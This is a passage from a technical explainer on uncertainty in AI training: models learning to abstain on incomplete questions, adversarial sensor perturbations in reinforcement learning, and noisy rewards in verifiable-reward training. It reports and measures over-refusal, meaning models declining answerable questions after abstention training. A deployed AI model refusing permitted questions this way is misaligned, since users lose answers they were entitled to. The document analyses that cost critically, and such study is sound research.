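where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If no sentence mentions missing information, the last term is zero. Suppose a model notices at sentence 10 that the dog's weight is missing. It earns 0.92 if it abstains after 12 sentences, 0.63 if it abstains after 40, and 0.13 if it writes 40 sentences and then guesses. A model could also raise its reward by noticing later, but the researchers found that it usually noticed at about the same point as before or earlier.

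They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a set of questions, about 60 per cent of which were unanswerable. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 14.7 per cent), and accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points. The reasoning became 44 per cent shorter.

The models probably didn't need the stopping term to learn to abstain. On most kinds of AbstentionBench question, training on $A$ alone raised abstention from 69 to 85 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter models, while the full reward raised it to 77 per cent. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 72 to 69 per cent with $A$ alone but stayed at 72 per cent with the full reward. The stopping term seems mainly to shorten the reasoning and preserve accuracy.

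### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the dog's owner what to supply. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, therefore also reward the explanation. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 written examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture with about 30 per cent unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

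| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information correctly named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9.4 to 68.1 per cent. The share that it declined while also correctly naming the problem rose from 0.6 to 55.1 per cent, compared with 46.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Most of this gain came from the written examples, which alone raised the figure to 37.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning without the explanation reward raised it to 50.2 per cent, and the explanation reward added about 5 points.

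These rewards don't teach a model to answer "I don't know" when a question is too hard. If the model is sure that a question is answerable, a wild guess earns at least 0, while "I don't know" earns −1. The rewards also give no credit for an answer based on a stated assumption, which counts as unsupported.

### The cost of needless refusals

A model trained to abstain might also refuse questions it could have answered, so it receives −1 for abstaining when the question is answerable. Suppose the model would answer 60 per cent of complete questions correctly and can always name what is missing from incomplete ones. It should abstain when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 62 per cent. Without the penalty, the threshold drops to 38 per cent.

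The measured rates, in per cent, bear out the objection:

| Model and training | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, before training | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| Abstain-R1 without the −1 penalty | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
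| DeepSeek 14B, before training | 18.6 | 0.0 | 91.8 |
| Prompted to check for missing information | 52.7 | 0.4 | 89.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 7.6 | 86.8 |

Abstain-R1 answers more answerable questions correctly than the model it was trained from, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on these questions. The fairer comparison is with the model they trained in the same way but without unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1's rate of needless refusals was about 20 points higher than that model's, and its rate of correct answers was about 10 points lower, which suggests that roughly half of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer.

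For DeepSeek 14B, a prompt alone achieved almost half of Judge-Then-Solve's gain in abstention, with hardly any needless refusals. The prompt came closer to Judge-Then-Solve on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that Gu and colleagues also tested. Abstention reached 65.8 per cent with the prompt and 72.4 per cent with Judge-Then-Solve, while needless refusals were 1.2 per cent with the prompt and 5.3 per cent with Judge-Then-Solve. The researchers accept the additional needless refusals because in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal.

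The harm from needless refusals also depends on how common incomplete questions are. If 50 of every 1,000 requests lack information, Abstain-R1's rates would give about 34 justified refusals and 194 needless ones. Judge-Then-Solve on DeepSeek 14B would give 44 justified refusals and 72 needless ones. Needless clarifying questions would do less harm, because a user can reply to them and still get an answer.

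### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the models above are small or old. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent ones on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". One version of the questions included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The table shows the results for five of the models, in per cent. The last column is approximate and calculated from the published rates.

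| Model | Abstains, correct answer offered | Abstains, correct answer removed | Correct when it answers, correct answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 59 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 52 |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake, but the threshold justifies some of them. Out of 100 questions that include the correct answer as an option, Astra gets about 34 right and 3 wrong, while Terra gets 52 right and 48 wrong. Terra scores higher if there is no penalty for errors. Astra scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.4, and at a penalty of c = 3 their average scores are about 0.25 and −0.93.

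Astra is much worse at detecting that the correct answer has been removed. Its abstentions rose by only 11 points, while its wrong answers rose from about 3 to 26 per cent. Across all eight models, abstention rose by an average of 5 points, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible. The questions were also complete, so a model that fails to detect a missing option might still detect missing information in a question, such as the dog's weight.

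## Wrong sensor readings, random and worst-case

If the dog's owner misreads the scales, her question contains every fact the model needs, but one of them is wrong. Robots have the same problem because no sensor is exact. Engineers describe the error either as random noise or by a limit on how large it can be.

Random noise has a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve). Suppose the delivery robot's position readings have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Most are within 20 centimetres of the truth, and if the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of only 2 centimetres. A worst-case description gives a limit on the error, such as 20 centimetres, but no probabilities. The error can be whichever one within that limit does the most harm. All 25 readings could be 20 centimetres too far left, and averaging them wouldn't help.

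The more inputs there are, the more this difference matters. The delivery robot's camera image has 49,152 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that changing any one of them by $x$ changes the estimated value of rolling forward by $0.01x$, and that each number is off by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file and too small for a person to see. If the directions of the errors are random, nearly all the changes cancel out and the estimate moves by about 0.009. If every error pushes the estimate down, it falls by 1.93. The robot at the dropped kerb valued rolling at 4.0 and waiting at 3.5, so the random errors would not affect its choice, but the worst ones would reverse it.

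### Acting on a false state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced a formal model of the worst case, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains the readings the agent might receive there. An imaginary opponent, the adversary, picks a reading $\hat s$ from this set. The agent acts as if it were in $\hat s$, but the world moves on from $s$. The value of a policy under the most harmful readings satisfies

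$$\tilde V^\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

This is the Bellman equation with a minimum added. The false reading $\hat s$ appears only in the policy, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true state. For a fixed policy, the adversary's task is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the actions are false readings and the reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

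The agent can't update a belief state, as it could in a partially observable process, because the readings have no fixed probabilities. The adversary picks them based on the policy, so they may change when the policy does. The model also differs from one with uncertain dynamics, where the agent reads the state correctly but doesn't know the transition probabilities, as when wet leaves make the robot's wheels slip.

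### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much the worst case changes. The agent can stay where it is or move from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. (The paper's appendix lists some transitions differently, but its values fit this version.) The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states.

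| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3, with true readings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, with the worst readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy is the best possible when the readings are true. The adversary defeats it by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3, so the agent always takes the wrong action. Tossing a coin earns 50 from every state, whatever the adversary shows, because the agent ignores the reading.

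In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but that isn't true here. Of the eight deterministic policies, the six that react to the reading earn nothing in the worst case. The other two, always staying and always moving, do worse than flipping a coin from at least one state. A random policy that ignores the reading and moves one time in ten does better than the coin flip, earning about 61, 66 and 63 from the three states.

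No policy is best from every state. A policy that was would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always staying does. If any reading made it move, the adversary could show that reading in state 2, so it would have to stay whatever it observed. But then it would earn nothing from state 1, where flipping a coin earns 50. The designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most. If all three are equally likely, always staying averages 67 and moving one time in ten averages 63.

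These results cover only policies that use the current reading. An agent that remembers earlier readings might do better.

### From lost value to a training penalty

The coin-tossing agent loses nothing to false readings because its action probabilities never change. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this, using the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. If the robot rolls forward with probability 0.9 on the true reading and 0.7 on a false one, and otherwise waits, the distance is 0.2. The loss of value is then limited by

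$$\max_s \bigl[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s)\bigr] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\bigr)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

A policy whose action probabilities barely change between neighbouring readings therefore can't lose much. But the limit is very loose. In the three-state example, $\alpha$ is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100, so the inequality is informative only if the distance is below about 0.005. It gives a reason to try smooth policies but rarely guarantees anything useful about their losses.

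To turn the bound into something a program can minimise, the researchers replace the total variation distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is easier to calculate. The distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence. Suppose the policy outputs a bell curve for one action, with centre $\mu(s)$ and a fixed width $\sigma$. The divergence between the curves for the true and false readings is then the squared shift of the centre divided by $2\sigma^2$. Adding this up over the states the agent visits, with the worst reading for each, gives the penalty:

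$$\text{penalty} = \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \frac{\bigl(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the steering angle has a width of 5 degrees and a false reading shifts its centre by 2 degrees, the term is 0.08, and the total variation distance is at most 0.2. A shift of 10 degrees gives a term of 2, which is 25 times as large. Training minimises a multiple of this penalty alongside the usual objective.

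The program has to find the worst reading for every state, but it can't follow the slope from the true reading, because the slope there is zero. It can add some randomness to the search, or it can calculate an upper limit on the penalty over all allowed readings and minimise that limit instead. For agents that pick the action with the highest value, the penalty applies whenever some allowed reading brings another action's value too close to that of the usual choice.

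### Scores with and without the penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated walking robots trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They rescaled the sensor readings to a common range and limited the error in each to 0.05 or 0.075. The strongest attack is the most harmful of the five they tried.

| Robot and training | True readings | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
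| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, with penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d, with penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, with penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random errors lowered the ordinary policies' scores by at most 8 per cent, while attacks within the same limits lowered them by 77 to 83 per cent. Testing with random noise therefore gives almost no information about the worst case. With the penalty, the attacks lowered scores by 60 per cent on Hopper, 50 per cent on Walker2d and only 8 per cent on Humanoid.

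The effect was even clearer in Atari games, where the attack could change each pixel by 1/255. In Pong, the ordinary agent's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, while the agent with the penalty still scored 21. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the ordinary agent's score fell from 34 to 0. An agent with one version of the penalty scored 30 with and without the attack, which was about 4 points lower than the ordinary agent on clean images.

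The worst-case score is probably lower than these attack scores, because a stronger attack may exist. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. On two simulated robots, earlier attacks had made the robot stop, but the learned adversary made it run backwards and collect negative rewards. It also further reduced the scores of policies trained with the penalty.

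The penalty was still effective in a later comparison. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) trained policies for HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, and allowed errors of up to 0.15. The strongest of four attacks reduced the ordinary policy's discounted return by 321 points, from 422, but reduced the return of the policy with the penalty by only 10, from 349. However, the penalty lowered the total reward on true readings from 5,275 to 4,320, so the improvements on true readings in the 2020 paper don't occur in every case.

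### Training on false readings

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried to teach agents to cope with false readings by attacking half of the training steps, but the policies hardly learned to walk. Even with true readings, the policies scored 174 on Hopper, −11 on Walker2d and 234 on Humanoid.

One likely reason is that the agent had to learn from misleading readings before it had learned the task. The attack also searched for readings with a low estimated value, meaning situations that look bad, instead of the most harmful readings, which are those that lead to the worst action. For example, an image of a blocked pavement has a low value but might only make the delivery robot wait. The 2021 paper adds that such attacks were too weak to prepare a policy for stronger ones.

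That paper's alternative, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the adversary against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed adversary, and repeats. The researchers argue that smoothing the network can't solve the whole problem, because the policy itself can be vulnerable. In a small grid with a goal and several traps, they calculated the best policy exactly, using a table instead of a neural network. An adversary that could shift the agent's position reading by one cell still made it walk into a trap repeatedly.

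Once the adversary's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable process, so its earlier readings become useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some ATLA agents a recurrent network and found that they were more robust. ATLA beat the smoothness penalty in a few of the paper's environments, and the two worked best together. The ATLA policies that Chen and colleagues trained lost more points than those with the penalty on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, they lost 172 of 346 points at the same error limit of 0.15.

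### Choosing by guaranteed value

A designer can also leave the trained network alone and change how the agent chooses its actions. CARRL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does this for agents that estimate action values. The agent considers every state within a set distance of its reading, calculates a lower bound on each action's estimated value across those states, and picks the action with the highest bound (as described by Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*).

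Suppose the robot's reading puts it one metre from the kerb, give or take 20 centimetres. At exactly one metre, the network estimates 4.0 for rolling and 3.5 for waiting. Somewhere in that range, the estimate for rolling drops to 1.0, but the estimate for waiting never drops below 3.2. An ordinary agent would roll, but CARRL would wait.

The lower limits come from passing a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. The calculated ranges can be wider than necessary. For example, suppose two features both equal the distance to the kerb, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Their difference is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately puts it between −0.4 and 0.4. CARRL narrows the ranges by approximating parts of the network with straight lines, but loose limits can still make the agent too cautious. The guarantee also covers only the network's estimates, so it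 is of little use if they are wrong.

### Certified lower bounds

Other methods try to guarantee the return itself. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that no allowed pixel change would alter any action in the Pong games they tested, which also guaranteed the score. In Road Runner, they could prove this for only 47.5 per cent of the actions. The effects of the other actions on later rewards are too complex to bound this way.

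Li and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to every reading on purpose. A false reading then only shifts the bell curve from which the agent's input comes, and the original and shifted curves still overlap. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the error is at most $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the curves is at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

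where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $x$. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the average return can't fall by more than this distance. In the researchers' tests on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, $\sigma$ was 0.05. An error of 0.05 gives a distance of 0.38, so an average return of 0.90 can't fall below 0.52. An error of 0.2 gives 0.95, and no useful guarantee is left. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger errors, but it would also make the agent fly worse.

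The guarantee is narrower than it looks, because the error limit covers the whole episode and the derivation assumes that only the first reading is wrong. A sensor that is off by 0.01 at each of 100 steps has a total error of 1.

The study mainly found that policies trained to avoid risk usually have higher guaranteed returns. The training objective was roughly the average return minus a multiple of the return's variance. In Lunar Lander, the guaranteed returns rose with risk aversion, then fell when risk aversion became too strong. The researchers explain this with the example of a machine that wears out and needs repair. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong wear reading is less likely to change its decision. An overly cautious policy wastes money on repairs.

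### What counts as a small error

Most of these methods apply the same numerical limit to every reading in every situation. Chen and colleagues tested whether this makes sense by adding a constant error to one of Hopper's 11 readings at a time. The policy scored 3,548 without errors. These are three of the readings:

| Reading with the error | Error of 0.2 | Error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the body | 3,576 | 3,584 |
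| Height | 2,169 | 1,094 |
| Speed at which the body turns | 3,396 | 415 |

A single limit for all sensor errors counts them as equally small, even though errors of the same size can have very different effects. An error of 0.4 in the body's angle did no harm, while the same error in its turning speed lowered the score by 88 per cent. Which reading matters more also depends on the size of the error, since height mattered more at 0.2 and turning speed at 0.4.

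Chen and colleagues propose to start from the harm instead. The designer picks a tolerated loss of return, and the method looks for the largest set of errors that stays within it. The limit for reading $i$ in state $s$ is

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here $g_i$ measures how quickly the expected outcome changes with the reading, $M_i$ is a cautious estimate of how much faster the harm grows as the error gets larger, and $\kappa$ rises with the tolerated loss. The limits are tighter for readings to which the policy is more sensitive, and they change as the robot moves.

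The researchers tested 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance. In 77 per cent of them, the loss under the strongest of four attacks stayed within the tolerance. Some of the other losses were far above it, such as a loss of 128 for one Walker2d policy with a tolerance of 40. The researchers also tuned one of the method's settings by hand for each robot and training method.

Even a loss within the tolerance can be serious, because the loss is measured in discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps ahead counts for only 5 per cent of its value, so a fall late in the episode adds little to the loss. On Hopper, a policy with the smoothness penalty lost 31 points of discounted return, within the tolerance of 40, but its undiscounted total reward fell from 3,203 to 1,198.

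The proposed method gives the errors that a policy can withstand, but a robot's makers still have to find out which errors their sensors produce. Each policy also gets its own limits, so two policies with similar losses under the same tolerance aren't necessarily equally robust. It is fairer to compare how large an error each can withstand. So far, the researchers have used the method only to evaluate policies, not to train them.

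### Small changes that remove a pedestrian

Numerical limits are even less informative for images. If each pixel can change only slightly, a pedestrian usually stays visible, even when the noise is obvious. But a realistic picture of the same street without the pedestrian may differ from the original in only a few pixels. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on such false images, which look plausible but show a different situation. The agents' defences included the smoothness penalty and DMBP, which uses earlier images to reconstruct the true one.

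| Task | Ordinary agent, true images | Ordinary agent, false images | Smoothness penalty, false images | DMBP, false images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −375.0 | −184.8 |
| Driving simulator | 40.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 20.8 |

In Pong, the penalty had given complete protection against pixel changes of 1/255, but it gave none here. The Freeway images also show that the numerical size of a change is a poor guide to the harm it does. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the realistic false images scored 0.999 against the true ones, while images with pixel changes of up to 15/255 scored between 0.59 and 0.75. Yet an agent with another image-restoring defence got a game score of about 29 on the much noisier images and only 22 on the realistic ones.

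The figures are averages over ten runs and vary widely in Doom and the driving simulator. The tests also assume an attacker who knows the true state and controls everything the camera sends, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary camera fault would do this much damage. When false images replaced only a quarter of the true ones, DMBP kept most of the score in Freeway (31.0) and Doom (65.4).

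A stronger smoothness penalty would not solve this problem. If the allowed errors included removing a pedestrian from the image, the penalty would train the robot to act the same way whether or not someone was crossing. When the pedestrian is missing from the current image, the robot can detect them only from earlier images or another sensor, such as lidar.

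## Wrong rewards

A wrong reward does its harm during training, because a finished policy usually acts without rewards, whereas a false sensor reading can mislead an agent at any time. The harm lasts after training because the wrong reward has changed the policy. Much recent research on wrong rewards concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker gives each of a language model's answers a reward of 1 or 0. A checker that compares text may reject 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. A language model used as a checker may accept a wrong answer because it sounds careful.

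### Scoring answers against each other

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits each update by giving no further benefit for changing a token's probability beyond a set amount, such as 20 per cent.

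Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker mistakenly rejects one of the right answers, the other's advantage rises to 2.65, while the rejected answer gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

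### When a bad checker still helps

A checker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the checker's errors are random, the direction of training depends only on $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$.

Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. The average reward is

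$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR}$$

and its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. In a large group, subtracting $q$ and dividing by $\sigma$ gives the average advantages:

$$\text{right: } \frac{\text{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{pJ}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{(1-p)J}{\sigma}$$

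The gap between them is $J/\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is positive, right answers have the higher advantage whenever $J$ is positive.

A checker with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has a $J$ of 0.6. If half the answers are wrong, the average advantage is 0.61 for right answers and −0.61 for wrong ones, so the model improves. With a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.6, $J$ is −0.1. Right answers now average −0.10 and wrong ones 0.10, so training slowly makes the model worse. If both rates are 0.6, the average advantage is zero for both right and wrong answers, and the model drifts according to which answers the checker happens to accept.

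Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how $p$ changes over time, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

This version assumes one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer. If $J$ is positive, however small, and the model is right at least occasionally, $p$ eventually falls to zero. The researchers conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning, and estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training without noise.

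But the delay grows as the model improves. According to the equation, going from 50 per cent wrong answers to 10 per cent takes about 1.7 times as many steps with the checker with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 as with a perfect checker, but getting to 1 per cent takes about three times as many. When almost every answer is right, a perfect checker's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies the few remaining errors. The noisy checker still rejects a tenth of the right answers, which keeps $\sigma$ large. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so slower learning can still mean a lower final score.

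Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python programming problems with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the designers know a checker's error rates, they can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

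$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

$\tilde r$ averages TPR for right answers and FPR for wrong ones, so $\hat r$ averages 1 and 0 respectively. The correction is unbiased because these are the rewards a perfect checker would give. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, an accepted answer earns 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5. Right answers then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the two rewards become 3 and −2. The averages are still correct, but individual rewards are much less reliable.

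In ordinary GRPO, this correction would do nothing at all. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another. Subtracting the group's mean cancels the first step, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the second, so the advantages are the same as before. Cai and colleagues point this out themselves and change the calculation. Their version subtracts the average of the other answers in the group and divides by a scale $s$ that is fixed or changes only slowly:

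$$a_i = \frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}_{j \ne i}(\hat r_j)}{s} = \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}_{j \ne i}(\tilde r_j)}{(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,s}$$

On the right-hand side, the shift still cancels, leaving only the division by $J$, which makes every update 1.67 times as large when $J$ is 0.6. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction also gives the reward more weight relative to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. It can't improve the average direction of the updates, because random errors leave that direction correct when $J$ is positive.

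A second version needs only the TPR. It gives an accepted answer a weight of 1 − TPR and a rejected one −TPR, which is 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.6, so training works by making wrong answers less likely. To estimate the TPR, a small language model rechecks a tenth of the rejected answers during training.

In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using a checker that accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 5 or 45 per cent of right ones, depending on their format. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 20.3 before training, 17.6 after training on the uncorrected rewards, and 31.2 and 31.9 after training with the two corrections.

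The theory doesn't easily explain these results. $J$ was at least 0.35 for either format, so uncorrected training should have raised the score slowly instead of lowering it, and larger updates seem unlikely to add 14 points. But the corrected runs also left out GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. No run in the comparison left out this division while using uncorrected rewards, so the gain may come from leaving it out rather than from the correction.

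### The dispute over wrong answers

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes two findings from 2025 that wrong rewards do little harm in RLVR. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on wrong answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, came within 5 per cent of what it reached when trained on right answers. Lv and colleagues found that models still improved greatly when up to 40 per cent of rewards were flipped at random.

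Zhu and Kang obtained the supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had used. In a sample of 20, 8 were right. Some problems had several correct answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer to each problem, compared the answers using software and a second language model, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 per cent of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

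They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different versions of the data:

- With only wrong answers, the model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than with right ones. (An appendix gives 8.6.) On two sets of competition problems, the gaps were 10.0 and 8.5 points.
- With a reward for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, it did as well as with the wrong answers or up to 5.6 points better.
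- With random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answers, it scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.
- With a mixture of right and wrong answers, the loss grew steadily, from 1.5 points when 10 per cent were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

They also tried five modified training methods on data with half the answers wrong. One was the second of Cai and colleagues' corrections, using the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO trained on the same faulty data.

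The cleaning may have missed some right answers. If only 16.4 per cent of the original answers were right, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more right answers about one time in a hundred. But a final check of 100 answers found no mistakes by the second language model. If any right answers were left in the data, the harm done by wholly wrong answers would be greater than 9 points.

Mistakes by annotators had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with the database queries that answer them, and found faults in 372. Two people worked on each correction, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected examples and tested them on questions that another group had corrected. Models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original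 examples. That is a large drop, but 62 per cent of those examples were faulty, so the result is weak evidence about datasets with only a few mistakes.

### Random flips and a wrong answer key

Separating random errors from fixed ones resolves much of the disagreement. If a program flips 40 per cent of rewards at random, it accepts 60 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.2 on every question. Learning should then be slow but in the right direction, which fits what Lv and colleagues reported.

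A mistake in the answer key is repeated every time the question comes up, so the error never averages out. Suppose the right answer is 12, the key has 15, and of the model's ten answers, five are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The checker rejects all the right answers and accepts three of the five wrong ones, so the TPR is 0, the FPR is 0.6 and $J$ is −0.6. The answers of 15 get an advantage of 1.53 and all the others get −0.65.

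| Case | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question, 40 per cent of rewards flipped at random | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Question with a correct key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question with the wrong key above | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

If 40 per cent of the keys are wrong in this way, the average $J$ over all questions is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36. That is better than the 0.2 for random flips, but the average is misleading because GRPO compares answers only within a question, so it pushes the model the wrong way on 40 per cent of questions. A correction based on overall error rates didn't help Zhu and Kang because multiplying every update by the same positive number can't reverse the ones that point the wrong way.

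The results of Shao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the new ones, because both groups trained on wrong answers to the same problems. Some of the supposedly wrong answers were right, which explains at least part of the difference between a loss of up to 5 per cent and one of 9 points. Both groups found that training on wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score above the untrained model's. But rewarding the format alone did at least as well, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned mathematics from wrong answers. When Zhu and Kang gave the models several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one.

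### Wrong labels that the model can match

A wrong label does less damage if the model never gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label inactive. The checker rejects every answer the model gives, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An active label is a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, like the 15 in the example, and training reinforces it.

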